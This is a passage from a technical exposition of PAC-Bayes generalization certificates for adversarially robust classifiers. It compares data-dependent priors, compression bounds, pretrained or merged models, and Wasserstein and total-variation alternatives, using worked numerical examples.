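The finite cover also works under attack. A threshold's robust errors depend on where x + r falls for negative inputs and where x − r falls for positive ones, so placing thresholds at the quantiles of both shifted distributions covers every case. This roughly doubles the number of thresholds, which adds only ln 2 ≈ 0.7 nats to the divergence.

### Whether such distributions matter in practice

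One objection is that real data don't come from a distribution built to defeat a particular algorithm. This objection is strong for thresholds, because a computer that stores numbers in 64 bits can represent at most 2^64 thresholds. A uniform prior over them gives a divergence of 44 nats, and hence a certificate of about 5% if the chosen threshold makes no errors on 1,000 examples.

Livni and Moran's theorem requires even more extreme domains. Their guaranteed homogeneous subset has size

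(ln applied m times to n) / (10m/γ)^(3m).

For two training examples and γ = ¼, the denominator is about 2.6 × 10¹¹, so the domain must have more than e^(e^(260 billion)) points before the formula guarantees even one point in the subset. The limitation might also occur in smaller domains, but the theorem doesn't establish that. The theorem is therefore compatible with the non-vacuous certificates that Mustafa and colleagues computed on real images. Livni and Moran themselves note that PAC-Bayes bounds seem to work in several relevant domains.

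The objection is weaker for models with many parameters. *Closure Properties for Private Classification and Online Prediction* (2020) notes that the Littlestone dimension of a finite class is at most the logarithm of its size, so the limitation technically doesn't apply to networks with weights of limited precision. But finite precision doesn't make the divergence small, as the earlier example with a million rounded weights showed.

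Because of the worst case, a user who fixes a prior over thresholds or network weights before seeing the data can't guarantee that the certificate will be informative whenever a robust classifier exists. That guarantee requires an assumption about the data, such as a margin larger than the attack or a known input distribution. For image data, such assumptions are hard to verify from a finite sample.

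## Priors trained on part of the data

Any prior over thresholds that is fixed before seeing data must fail on some distributions. But the PAC-Bayes theorem only requires the prior to be independent of the examples used to certify the posterior, so we can use other examples to choose it. Some methods also let the prior depend on those used for certification, but this adds terms to the bound.

### Splitting the sample

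Divide the m examples at random into S₁, with m₁ examples, and S₂, with m₂. Train a prior P₁ on S₁ by any method at all, then choose the posterior. Clerico, Deligiannidis and Doucet (2022), in *Conditionally Gaussian PAC-Bayes*, give the resulting bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, for all posteriors Q at once,

kl( risk of Q on S₂ ‖ true risk of Q ) ≤ ( KL(Q‖P₁) + ln(2√m₂/δ) ) / m₂.

Once S₁ is fixed, P₁ is an ordinary prior, so the usual proof applies to S₂. The posterior may depend on both S₁ and S₂, and the robust loss can replace the ordinary loss as before.

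Training the prior on part of the data leaves fewer examples for computing the certificate. In the earlier example with 60,000 examples, an empirical risk of 0.10 and a divergence of 5,000, the certificate was 0.26. Suppose a prior trained on half the examples lowers the divergence to 500. With the remaining 30,000 examples and the same empirical risk, the certificate is 0.16. An even split helps roughly when it cuts the divergence by more than half.

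### Choosing from a list fixed in advance

Suppose someone writes down priors P₁, P₂, … before seeing the certifying examples, with positive weights π₁, π₂, … that sum to 1. They may then pick any prior on the list after seeing those examples, if they replace the divergence in the bound by

KL(Q‖P_j) + ln(1/π_j).

Li and Long (2026) prove this in *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* by applying the ordinary theorem to the mixture of all the priors. The mixture gives every set at least π_j times the probability that P_j gives it, so the divergence from the mixture exceeds the divergence from P_j by at most ln(1/π_j). Their version also lets the user check the certificate after every new example and stop at any time, which adds ln(n(n + 1)) after n examples, or 22 nats at 60,000.

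Choosing from a list of twenty equally weighted priors adds only 3.0 nats to the bound's complexity term, and choosing from a million adds 13.8. But a list can't replace training, because covering every combination of ten candidate values for each of a million weights would add 2.3 million nats. The two methods work well together. For example, one could train ten priors on S₁, each against attacks of a different radius, and use S₂ to choose among them, which would add 2.3 nats.

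### A private prior that uses every example

Dziugaite and Roy (2018), in *Data-dependent PAC-Bayes priors via differential privacy*, avoid the split by choosing the prior with a purely differentially private algorithm, where e^ε is the largest factor by which replacing one example can change a probability. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, for all posteriors Q at once,

kl( empirical risk ‖ true risk ) ≤ ( KL(Q‖P(S)) + ln(4√m/δ) ) / m + ε²/2 + ε√( ln(4/δ)/(2m) ).

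The proof compares the actual sample and prior with a pair in which the sample is drawn independently of the prior. Privacy implies that the probability of any event under the actual pair, including failure of the bound, is at most e^k times its probability under the independent pair, plus δ/2. Here k = ε²m/2 + ε√(m ln(4/δ)/2). It is therefore enough to apply the ordinary theorem with the much stricter failure probability e^(−k)·δ/2. This adds k + ln 2 to the numerator, and dividing by m gives the two new terms.

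A differentially private prior needs a very strong privacy guarantee. The table assumes 60,000 examples, δ = 0.05, an empirical risk of 0.10 and a posterior equal to the prior.

| ε | Cost of privacy in nats | Certificate | Largest τ for a Gibbs draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 6.6 | 0.107 | 300 |
| 0.1 | 336 | 0.135 | 3,000 |
| 0.5 | 7,700 | 0.31 | 15,000 |
| 1 | 30,400 | 0.58 | 30,000 |

The last column refers to one way of getting a private prior, by centring a Gaussian on a single random weight vector. That vector is drawn with density proportional to a base density times exp(−τ · average training loss). If the loss lies between 0 and 1, the draw is private with ε = 2τ/m. This also holds for a worst-case loss, because replacing one example still changes the average by at most 1/m.

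At τ = 3,000, lowering a network's average loss by one percentage point multiplies its density relative to the base density by e^30. With a million weights, that may not be enough to make drawing a good network likely, since poor networks can outnumber good ones by a far larger factor.

Sampling exactly from this distribution is also intractable, so Dziugaite and Roy propose stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, a form of gradient descent with added noise whose samples approach the distribution over time. They prove that the centre of the prior need not be private as long as its distribution is close to a private one in 2-Wasserstein distance. This is the root-mean-square distance between draws from the two distributions when the draws are paired as closely as possible. The certificate then depends on a proven upper bound on this distance, and such a bound is hard to get for a real network.

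### A Gibbs prior that uses every example

One might prefer to use the whole distribution with density proportional to exp(−γ · empirical risk) as the prior, instead of a Gaussian around one draw from it. This Gibbs prior is an exact function of the sample, so disclosing it isn't private, even though a single draw is. Rivasplata and colleagues treat it separately. They show that the distribution is stable, meaning that replacing one example changes it only slightly, and use this to bound the exponential average in the PAC-Bayes proof. For a fixed γ and any learning rule, with probability at least 1 − δ,

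true risk − empirical risk ≤ (1/√m) · ( KL(Q‖P_S) + 2(1 + 2γ/√m) + ln((1 + √e)/δ) ).

The divergence is now divided by √m instead of m. With 60,000 examples, every 100 nats of divergence adds 0.41 to the bound. Even if the posterior equals the prior, the other terms add 0.09 at γ = 1,000 and 0.22 at γ = 3,000. The formula is useful mainly when the learner samples from a Gibbs distribution at a modest γ, because the divergence is then zero.

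Rivasplata and colleagues state the bound for one learning rule fixed in advance, though the change-of-measure step would also cover all posteriors at once. They also extend the conversion for private priors to other PAC-Bayes bounds, with the same added penalty.

### Certifying inputs without their labels

Choosing the prior after seeing the certifying inputs can invalidate the certificate, even if the labels are not used. Li and Long give an example. Suppose the inputs are continuous and every label is 0. After seeing the certifying inputs, we define a classifier that outputs 0 on exactly those inputs and 1 everywhere else. We use a point mass on this classifier as both the prior and the posterior, so the divergence is zero. The classifier makes no errors on the certifying sample but errs on every new input. With 500 certifying examples and δ = 0.05, the formula gives an invalid certificate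 of 1.35% when the true risk is 100%.

The prior must therefore be independent of the certifying inputs as well as their labels.

The robust loss doesn't prevent the problem. Let the inputs be uniform between 0 and 1, take r = 10⁻⁵, and let the classifier output 0 within r of each of the 500 certifying inputs. It makes no robust errors on the sample, but the region it labels correctly has a total length of at most 0.01, so its true risk is at least 99%.

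Pretraining a network on all the images without labels, then certifying it on some of them, violates the same condition. The resulting error in the certificate would probably be much smaller than in a construction designed to break the bound, but the theorem no longer limits it. Pretraining can safely use the inputs in S₁ or a separate pool of unlabelled data.

### When data in the prior are necessary

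Splitting might seem to be only a substitute for knowing the data distribution. *On the role of data in PAC-Bayes bounds* proves that it can do more. The paper uses a linear bound with a parameter β between 0 and 1:

true risk ≤ (1/β) · empirical risk + ( KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ) ) / (2β(1 − β)m).

For a fixed learning rule, the data-free prior with the smallest expected divergence is the average of the posterior over all samples that one might have drawn. Someone who knew the distribution could compute it. Call its expected divergence I, and let I′ be the smallest expected divergence from a prior that may also depend on S₁. If the split is random, it gives a better bound on average when

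I/m − I′/m₂ > ln(1/δ) · m₁/(m·m₂).

For an even split and δ = 0.05, this means I > 2I′ + 3.0.

The paper's example is a linear classifier trained on 100 examples. A few input coordinates carry the label, and a great many carry only Gaussian noise. The learner goes through the examples once, using step size 1/t on the t-th example, so noise from the first example enters the weights at full strength and noise from the last at one hundredth of that. Adding a little fresh noise to the final weights makes them random. No data-free prior can predict the noise accumulated from the examples, and the first 24 examples contribute about 98% of its variance.

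In this example, the best data-free prior gives an expected bound above 1, even though it is chosen with full knowledge of the distribution. A prior that also depends on the first 24 examples gives an expected bound of about 0.15. The classifier is still trained on all 100 examples, but only the other 76 are used to certify it.

This result is for one learning rule and one family of bounds. A learner that weighted all examples equally would accumulate less noise and might not need such a prior.

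The researchers also tested the idea on neural networks, using Gaussian posteriors centred on weights trained by stochastic gradient descent. They report an 11% bound on standard risk for MNIST, where the best previously published bound was 46%. They tried to approximate the ideal prior with and without extra held-out data, and the advantage of the extra data shrank considerably as the training set grew.

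### Priors for robust classifiers

For a robust certificate, the prior P₁ should be trained on S₁ against adversarial attacks. Weak attacks may produce a worse prior, but they don't invalidate the certificate, because P₁ only has to be independent of S₂. The examples in S₂ still need a verifier, but there are fewer of them than in the full sample.

In the two-point example, a learner trained in the ordinary way that sets its threshold at the largest negative input has zero standard risk. But any attacker can push that input across the threshold, so the robust risk is one half. A point-mass prior at that threshold can't support any better posterior.

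Now let the perturbation radius r equal s, the distance from each input to the midpoint c, so that only the threshold at c is robust. If 500 of 1,000 examples are used for the prior, they almost certainly contain both labels and therefore determine c. If the prior is a point mass at c, so is the posterior. It then makes no robust errors on the other 500 examples, and its certificate is 1.35% at δ = 0.05.

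A Gaussian prior centred at the same point gives a certificate of 58% if the certifying labels are balanced. The learned centre is perfect, but the prior still has a density, and narrowing it doesn't change the certificate. Making the prior depend on data is therefore not enough to prevent the collapse at r = s.

For averaged adversarial risks, the attack used in the certificate may target the prior but not the posterior, as in the experiments of Viallard and colleagues. If the prior comes from S₁, the perturbation of each example in S₂ depends only on S₁, that example and fresh randomness, so the losses in S₂ are still independent across examples. An attack on the posterior would depend on every example in S₂, because the posterior does, and the proof would fail. Training can still use attacks on the posterior, as long as they don't enter the certified average.

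The worst-case loss has no such restriction, because its maximum is over the whole ball for each classifier separately.

A well-trained prior makes the restriction less serious. By Pinsker's inequality, if KL(Q‖P) is 0.02, the error probabilities of the two Gibbs classifiers on any input differ by at most 0.1, so points that fool the prior usually fool the posterior too. If the divergence is 5, the inequality gives no useful limit, and the attack may miss perturbations that fool the posterior.

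### Comparison with a plain test set

A point-mass prior leaves the posterior no freedom, so the 500 certifying examples serve only as a test set. But for a single classifier fixed in advance, the binomial distribution gives a better bound directly. With no errors on m₂ examples, it is

1 − δ^(1/m₂),

which is 0.60% for 500 examples, less than half of the PAC-Bayes certificate. The difference comes from the extra ln(2√m₂) in the PAC-Bayes numerator, here 3.8 nats, which pays for covering every posterior at once.

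The comparison is similar for a neural network, because a test-set bound on robust risk needs the same verifier as a PAC-Bayes bound. Suppose a network trained on S₁ has a verified error of 10% on 30,000 further images. A test-set bound gives 10.4%, and a PAC-Bayes bound with the posterior equal to the prior gives 10.7%. If the posterior moves 100 nats away from the prior, its verified error must fall to about 7.9% to match the test-set bound.

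Picard-Weibel and colleagues re-examined 14 published PAC-Bayes certificates that used priors trained on part of the data, and found that a test-set bound was better in 13 of them. They argue that the narrow priors needed for tight certificates keep the posterior almost equal to the prior, which makes PAC-Bayes an unnecessarily complicated way to compute a test-set bound. García-Pérez and colleagues point out that on CIFAR-10 the posteriors had negligible divergence from their priors and performed no better than the priors. These results are for standard risk, but the argument doesn't depend on the loss.

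### What PAC-Bayes can offer in return

One reply is that a PAC-Bayes posterior can learn from all the data. Retraining a classifier on S₁ and S₂ together would probably improve it, but a test-set bound would cover only the version trained on S₁. The PAC-Bayes advantage matters only if the posterior learns something from S₂, and the negligible divergences on CIFAR-10 suggest that it often doesn't.

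With a data-free prior, all m examples can both train the posterior and certify it. If there are no errors, this beats a test set of size t when

KL(Q‖P) < (m/t) · ln(1/δ) − ln(2√m/δ).

If the test set is a fifth of the data and δ = 0.05, the limit is 9.2 nats for 60 examples and 5.8 nats for 60,000. Simple models trained on small samples can stay within it, but a neural network with a divergence in the thousands can't.

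In the threshold example with s = 0.1 and a uniform prior from −1 to 1, 60 examples and no attacker give a divergence of 2.3 nats and a PAC-Bayes certificate of 12.5%, compared with 22.1% from 12 test examples. If the attacker leaves only s − r = 10⁻⁶, the divergence rises to 13.8 nats and the certificate to 27.8%, which is worse than the test-set result. Ten examples are almost always enough to learn this threshold, so one could hold out the other 50 and get 5.8% in both cases. The small-sample argument therefore applies only to problems where training requires most of the data. The linear classifier trained on 100 examples may be one, because leaving out its early examples would change the learned weights a great deal.

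Another reply is that a test-set bound holds for a classifier chosen before the test, but people often compare many candidates on the same test set and report the best. Li and Long measured the effect of this selection with two language models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. For one model, they repeatedly drew 150 problems at random, chose the best of 25 combinations of prompts and sampling settings, and computed an ordinary 95% upper bound on its error. The bound was below the error on the remaining problems in 22.5% of draws, compared with an average of 5.6% for settings fixed in advance. Their PAC-Bayes certificate was never below the error on the remaining problems in 12,000 selections across four such experiments.

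A test-set bound remains valid after choosing from a finite list of candidates if δ is divided by their number, which adds ln 25 ≈ 3.2 nats to the ln(1/δ) term here. Li and Long acknowledge that other corrected methods gave tighter bounds than theirs in their largest experiments. The case for PAC-Bayes is stronger when the search is continuous, such as gradient descent over posteriors on S₂. The PAC-Bayes bound already holds for every posterior that such a search could reach, while no finite correction covers them all.

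### Which sense of distribution-free survives

All these methods keep the certificate valid for every distribution, as long as the examples are independent and the prior meets the method's condition. Splitting the data also recovers part of a stronger property, that the certificate is informative for every distribution.

If some threshold classifies a distribution perfectly, then a threshold chosen to make no errors on 500 examples from it has risk above 1% with probability at most 1.3%. A point mass at the chosen threshold can then serve as the prior for another 500 examples. If the threshold errs on five of them, the certificate is 3.6%. Although no single prior gives such certificates for all these distributions, this procedure for choosing the prior does. Livni and Moran's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it concerns priors that are independent of the whole sample.

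The same holds under attack if some threshold has zero robust risk and the learner picks one with no robust errors on S₁. The two-point example with r = s is then no longer an exception if the prior is a point mass. A plain test set gives the same guarantee with a smaller bound.

For neural networks, the guarantee depends on whether training on S₁ finds a robust classifier whenever one exists, and nobody has proved that the methods in use do this. A certificate with a trained prior is therefore valid for every distribution, but informative only for those on which that training succeeds.

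## Priors from knowledge of the task, priors with point masses, and distances other than KL

Training the prior on part of the sample leaves fewer examples for the certificate. Basing the prior on outside information, such as the distribution of the inputs or a network trained on other data, keeps the whole sample available for certification. If the prior gives individual networks positive probability, a posterior concentrated on one of them has finite KL divergence from the prior. One can also replace KL with a distance that stays finite for such a posterior when the prior has a density.

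### Known inputs and symmetries

For thresholds under attack, a finite list of thresholds at quantiles of the inputs shifted up and down by r covers every case. In the two-point example, the inputs are at c − s and c + s. When r = s, only the threshold at c is robust, and the shifted inputs are at c − 2s, c and c + 2s. A uniform prior on these three values puts mass 1/3 on c, so a posterior concentrated at c has a KL divergence of ln 3 ≈ 1.1 from the prior. With 1,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the certificate is 0.82%.

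The user must know how the inputs are distributed, but not their labels. The user can estimate this distribution from a separate pool of unlabelled inputs. With 100,000 of them, the estimated share of inputs below each threshold is within about half a percentage point of the true share for all thresholds at once, with 99% probability. A poor estimate makes the certificate looser but not invalid. But if the pool contains the inputs used to compute the certificate, the prior depends on the sample and the theorem no longer applies.

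The same condition applies when training data include extra measurements that the deployed classifier won't have. *Quantifying the Value of Privileged Information Using a PAC-Bayesian Approach* (2026) starts from distributions over classifiers that use these measurements and maps them to distributions over classifiers that don't. The map can't increase the KL divergence, but anyone who estimates it from data must use examples outside the certifying sample.

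A symmetry of the task can also determine where to put the prior. Suppose the user knows that x and −x are equally likely and have opposite labels. The midpoint c in the two-point example must then be zero, and a point mass there gives a certificate of 0.71% at r = s. If the symmetry is slightly wrong and the midpoint is 0.01, the certificate is still valid, but it rises to 56% on a balanced sample.

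Neural networks also have weight symmetries: reordering a layer's hidden units leaves the function unchanged. *PAC--Bayes Bounds on Quotient Parameter Spaces* (2026) merges equivalent weight vectors before computing the bound, which keeps the risk the same and can't increase the divergence. If reordering leaves the prior unchanged, merging F equivalent orderings reduces the divergence by at most ln F. For a layer of 512 units, this is about 2,690 nats, which is small compared with the 1.81 million nats in the earlier example of a network with a million weights. A single network's divergence from a Gaussian prior remains infinite after merging, because its finitely many equivalent weight vectors have total probability zero under the prior.

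The user must choose the symmetry before looking at the certifying examples. Someone who notices in those examples that mirrored images keep their labels, and then builds this into the prior, has used the sample twice.

### Pretrained models and models from other tasks

Every classifier under the prior can contain the same fixed pretrained network, provided the network's training data excluded the examples used to compute the certificate. Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, use this approach for language models that judge whether an answer to a prompt is safe. They freeze the pretrained weights and learn a small correction, called an adaptor, so only the adaptor adds to the divergence, however large the pretrained model is.

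One adaptor for Llama-Guard-3-8B, a judge with 32 layers, learns a single number per layer and stores it in two bits. These numbers take 64 bits in total, but the scale factors needed to decode them take another 512. Lamb and colleagues replaced the 32 scale factors with one shared 16-bit factor, which reduced the total from 576 bits to 80. Including the few bits that mark where the code ends, the divergence falls from 410 nats to 63. For 10,000 examples, an empirical error of 10% and δ = 0.05, this lowers the PAC-Bayes-kl certificate from 21% to 14%.

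Lamb and colleagues report non-vacuous and often tight certificates across five judges and four benchmarks. They found the complexity of the adaptor affected the certificate more than the size of the pretrained model did. A choice among K configurations made after seeing the sample takes log₂ K bits to encode, rounded up, so a choice among five takes 3 bits, or about 2 nats.

These certificates bound standard risk. The prompts used to compute them may include adversarial ones, but the guarantee holds only for future prompts from the same distribution, so it doesn't cover an attacker who studies the judge and writes new prompts to fool it. A robust certificate would have to bound the judge's worst error over all permitted changes to each prompt.

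Undetected overlap between the pretraining data and the certifying sample can make a certificate false, and the calculation won't show it. Suppose the pretraining data contained half of the certifying examples with their labels, the network memorized them, and its true error is 20%. Its error on the certifying sample is then about 10%, and the calculation gives the 80-bit adaptor a certificate of 14%. A user who can't inspect the pretraining data can avoid the problem by collecting the certifying sample after the model's release.

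*Model Merging is Secretly Certifiable* (Kim, Gouk and colleagues, 2025) averages the weights of several networks trained on other tasks and learns only the coefficients of the average. The prior is a Gaussian centred on equal coefficients. If training moves each of ten coefficients by one prior standard deviation without changing the Gaussian's width, the KL divergence is 5 nats, whatever the size of the networks. With 100 examples, an empirical error of 10% and δ = 0.05, the certified bound on the error is 29%.

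They report non-trivial guarantees from as few as 100 examples for models including ViT-B, an image classifier, and Mistral-7B, a language model. When there were many coefficients to learn, such as one per layer of each network, they often had to minimize the bound itself to get a non-vacuous result. The guarantees are again for standard risk. For a robust certificate, the source networks would probably need adversarial training, since averaging vulnerable networks may not produce a robust one. The source networks must not have been trained on the certifying examples, and the user can't pick them for their performance on those examples unless the bound accounts for that choice.

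### One compressed network as the posterior

*Notes on Deep Learning Theory* (2020) describes coding as a way around the infinite divergence of a single network. A code gives every network on a countable list its own string of bits, and no string is the beginning of another. The numbers 2^(−B), where B is the length of each network's string, then add up to at most 1. One can therefore use a prior that gives each network probability at least 2^(−B). For a point mass on one network,

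KL(Q‖P) ≤ B ln 2,

with equality if the prior probability is exactly 2^(−B).

If a network described in B bits makes no errors on m examples, the certificate is about 1 − 2^(−B/m), ignoring the small confidence term. At one bit per example, the bound is therefore about one half. With two labels, the bound thus reaches chance level when describing the network takes as many bits as listing every label in the sample. With 60,000 examples and an empirical error of 10%, it reaches chance level at about 31,900 bits, or 4.0 kilobytes.

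*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (2018) used a prior of this kind with a point mass on a compressed network. A code for such a network can list the positions of the non-zero weights and the quantized value of each. Suppose 10,000 of a million weights are non-zero and each takes one of 16 values. A simple code uses 20 bits for each position and 4 for each value, or about 240,500 bits in total with the list of values. With 60,000 examples and no errors, the certificate is 94%. A more efficient code for the positions describes the same network in about 121,300 bits, which reduces the certificate to 75%.

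*PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (2022) uses a tighter PAC-Bayes bound and a universal prior, which gives more probability to networks that a short program can produce. Nobody can compute the length of the shortest program in general, but the length of any actual encoding of the network gives an upper bound. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) notes that the size of the stored model file is enough to compute an informative bound. More recent work has applied compression bounds to large language models. *Behavioral Capacity Certificates for Quantized Language Models* (2026) pools the prior probability of quantized networks that behave identically, which saves log₂ F bits when there are F such networks with equal prior probability.

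For robust risk, a verifier needs to check only one network, as with a disintegrated bound. That network must be the compressed one, because rounding the weights may reduce robustness.

Minimizing the joint description length of the network and its errors doesn't always give the best predictor. In *Overfitting and Generalizing with (PAC) Bayesian Prediction in Noisy Binary Classification*, Zhu, Ohannessian and Srebro (2026) analyse a rule that minimizes the bits needed to describe the errors plus λ times the divergence between the posterior and the prior. At λ = 1, the rule's standard (non-adversarial) error can approach about 28% as the sample size m grows, even if a posterior with a small divergence has an error of 10%. The same worst case applies to point masses under discrete priors and to randomized posteriors under continuous priors. Letting λ grow roughly like √m removes this excess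 error. A certificate computed afterwards is valid for any λ, but a poor choice of λ may make the certified error bound large.

### The two-point example on a grid

If the prior is uniform on 1,000 thresholds that include c, a point mass at c has a divergence of ln 1,000 ≈ 6.9 from the prior and makes no robust errors, even at r = s. With 1,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the PAC-Bayes certificate is 1.4%. A union bound over the 1,000 thresholds gives 0.99%, because it can use the exact binomial bound for each threshold.

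If c is not on the grid, every grid threshold has a robust risk of one half at r = s, so rounding a learned threshold to the nearest grid point would remove all its robustness. The certificate remains valid, but on a balanced sample of 1,000 examples it is 58% for a point mass on any grid point and 56% if the posterior equals the prior.

For smaller r, the grid does no better than a density. With neighbouring thresholds 0.002 apart, every interval of robust thresholds inside the grid contains a grid point if s − r is at least 0.001. At s − r = 0.001, a uniform density on [−1, 1] has the same divergence of 6.9 and the same certificate of 1.4%.

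Because a short program computes √2 to any precision, a universal prior gives positive probability to c = √2, which a uniform grid could miss. But there are only countably many programs, so even this prior gives most real numbers probability zero.

The resolution of the measurements can justify a grid. Suppose an input is the brightness of one pixel, a whole number from 0 to 255. The midpoint between two inputs is a multiple of one half, so 511 thresholds include every possible c. A uniform prior over these thresholds gives a certificate of 1.3% at r = s wherever the midpoint lies.

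If the attacker must also submit whole numbers, even a prior with a density avoids the collapse. For inputs at 90 and 110 and r = 10, the attacker can move each by at most 9, so every threshold in [99, 101) is robust. A uniform density from 0 to 255 gives these thresholds a probability of 2/255, and the certificate is 1.2%. The exact collapse therefore depends on letting the attacker use any real number. But the resolution of the images doesn't provide a short list of weight vectors that includes a robust neural network.

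### Wasserstein distance in place of KL

The Wasserstein-1 distance W₁(Q,P) is the smallest average distance one must move probability to turn P into Q. For point masses at weight vectors w and w₀, it equals ‖w − w₀‖, whereas their KL divergence is infinite unless w = w₀. *Learning-to-Optimize with PAC-Bayesian Guarantees* (2024) calls it a major advantage that the prior no longer restricts where the posterior can put its mass.

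*Integral Probability Metrics PAC-Bayes Bounds* proves a bound of this kind for losses between 0 and 1 and a prior independent of the sample. For each classifier, take the difference between its true and empirical risk and square it. Assume that, with probability at least 1 − δ/2 over the sample, this squared gap changes by at most K times the distance between any two classifiers. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, for all posteriors Q at once,

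true risk ≤ empirical risk + √( K · W₁(Q,P) + ln(2m/δ)/(2(m − 1)) ).

The assumption replaces the change-of-measure step in the KL proof. The average squared gap under Q exceeds the average under P by at most K · W₁(Q,P), and we can bound the average under P because P does not depend on the sample. K must shrink like 1/m for the whole bound to shrink like 1/√m.

If we assume only that the loss is L-Lipschitz in the weights, the resulting bound never improves on the one for a fixed starting classifier w₀, as Picard-Weibel and colleagues point out. The bound adds 2L‖w − w₀‖ to the gap at w₀, while training can lower the empirical risk by at most L‖w − w₀‖. The Wasserstein theorem can do better because K depends on how the gap changes with the weights, and the gap is an average over m examples.

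*Optimal Transport PAC-Bayes Bounds* (Beck, Ochs and Fadili, 2026) extends the approach to other ways of measuring the cost of moving probability. One theorem covers Wasserstein-p distances, provided the loss changes by at most G times the pth power of the distance between classifiers. For p > 1 and a continuous range of weights, this assumption is too strong to be useful because it forces the loss to be the same for all weights. If one divides a path of length d into N equal steps, the loss can change by at most N · G · (d/N)^p along the path, which tends to zero as N grows. The theorem can still apply to a finite grid of weights, such as the one in the paper's regression experiment.

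### Why robust errors break the smoothness assumption

In the two-point example at r = s, the robust risk jumps from zero at threshold c to one half at every other threshold, because every other threshold errs on all inputs with one of the two labels. The squared gap also jumps at c unless the sample has equally many positive and negative labels. A sample of 1,000 examples is balanced this way only 2.5% of the time, so the Wasserstein theorem's assumption almost always fails.

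A margin γ makes the loss continuous in the threshold t. Let M = y(x − t) − r, which measures how far an example stays on the correct side of t after the worst perturbation. The loss is 1 if M ≤ 0, 0 if M ≥ γ, and 1 − M/γ in between. It is never below the robust loss, and moving the threshold by a distance d changes it by at most d/γ. But the threshold at c has zero loss only if s − r ≥ γ.

At r = s, no continuous replacement for the robust loss helps. Any upper bound on the robust loss has a risk of at least one half at every threshold t other than c. If that risk is continuous in t, it is also at least one half at c.

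The margin loss can yield a useful bound when r is smaller. For a list of M classifiers and a loss that is G-Lipschitz in the classifier, *Integral Probability Metrics PAC-Bayes Bounds* proves the bound with K = 8G ln(4M/δ)/m. Suppose there are 1,000 thresholds spaced 0.002 apart between −1 and 1, c is one of them and is near zero, s − r = γ = 0.01, m = 1,000 and δ = 0.05. The Wasserstein distance between a uniform prior and a point mass at c is then about 0.5, which gives a vacuous bound of 213%. The KL certificate for the same prior and posterior is 1.4%.

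If the prior is instead a point mass one grid step from c, the KL divergence is infinite and the Wasserstein bound is 15%. But this neighbouring threshold is also robust, and because it was fixed in advance, an ordinary test-set bound certifies it at 0.30%. With 60,000 examples, the Wasserstein bound can remain useful with a prior much farther from the posterior, so the comparison is less one-sided.

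### Total variation and uniform convergence

A total variation bound doesn't require a smooth loss. *Integral Probability Metrics PAC-Bayes Bounds* assumes uniform convergence instead, meaning a bound u(m, δ) on the absolute gap between true and empirical risk for all classifiers at once. With probability at least 1 − δ, for all posteriors Q,

true risk ≤ empirical risk + √( u(m, δ/2)² · TV(Q,P) + ln(2m/δ)/(2(m − 1)) ).

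The total variation distance between a point mass and any prior with a density is 1, the largest possible value, so the choice of density has no effect on the bound. The guarantee comes from uniform convergence.

This works for thresholds, even at r = s. A threshold's robust risk is the sum of the probability that a negative input plus r lies above it and the probability that a positive input minus r lies below it. Standard inequalities control both probabilities for all thresholds at once. With 1,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the true risk exceeds the empirical risk by at most 8.6 percentage points. The total variation bound is about 12% for a threshold with no robust errors. The paper describes its bound as always improving on uniform convergence, but here the extra term makes the bound worse.

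Both bounds are informative for every distribution that some threshold classifies robustly, given enough examples. This doesn't contradict Livni and Moran's theorem, which is about bounds that use KL divergence.

Uniform convergence is a much stronger requirement for neural networks. For standard risk, one version of the bound uses the VC dimension, the largest number of points a class can label in every possible way. For robust risk, the bound uses the corresponding dimension of the robust losses, which may be larger. The bound also contains a constant that the paper doesn't specify. If the constant were 1 and the dimension a million, a gap below 0.25 with 60,000 examples would require a total variation distance below about 0.004. Two Gaussians of equal width at that distance have a KL divergence of about 0.00004 nats, so the KL bound would be far tighter. The paper leaves open whether one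 can prove such high-probability bounds without assuming uniform convergence.

Beck and colleagues compared KL, total variation and transport bounds on handwritten 3s and 5s from Pendigits, a dataset of recorded pen movements. They trained a network's features and the centre of the prior on 40% of the data, then moved the centre of a Gaussian posterior towards a classifier trained on another 30%. The KL bound was tighter until the posterior had moved about 80% of the way, and the transport bounds were tighter after that. They note that transport distances other than total variation require further assumptions about the class and the loss.

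Some work uses the Wasserstein distance between data distributions instead of between distributions over classifiers. *Distributionally Robust PAC-Bayesian Control* (2026) bounds the risk over all data distributions within a distance ρ of the training distribution, with a penalty of ρ times each controller's sensitivity to the data. An attacker who moves every input by at most r changes the data distribution by at most r in this distance. Such a bound could therefore cover the attack for losses that are smooth in the inputs, which excludes the 0–1 loss.

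### What each remedy requires

In the table, "valid for every distribution" assumes independent examples and a loss between 0 and 1.

| Remedy | What the user must know or assume | Valid for every distribution? | Informative on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior trained on part of the sample | Nothing beyond independent examples | Yes | Distributions where that training finds a robust classifier |
| Cover from the input distribution | The input distribution, or a separate pool of inputs | Yes, even if the estimate is wrong | Distributions close to the estimate, if the list includes a robust classifier |
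| Symmetry | A symmetry chosen before seeing the sample | Yes, even if the task lacks the symmetry | Tasks where the symmetry places the prior near robust classifiers |
| Pretrained or merged models | No overlap between their training data and the sample | Yes, if there is no overlap | Tasks where a small adjustment gives a robust classifier |
| Point masses on compressed networks | A code fixed in advance | Yes | Tasks with an accurate, robust network that takes well under one bit per example to describe |
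| Wasserstein distance | A squared gap that is smooth in the classifier | No, only where the smoothness condition holds | Distributions with a margin left after the attack and a prior close enough to the posterior |
| Total variation | Uniform convergence of the robust losses | Yes, if uniform convergence holds for every distribution | Every distribution with a robust classifier in the class, given enough data |
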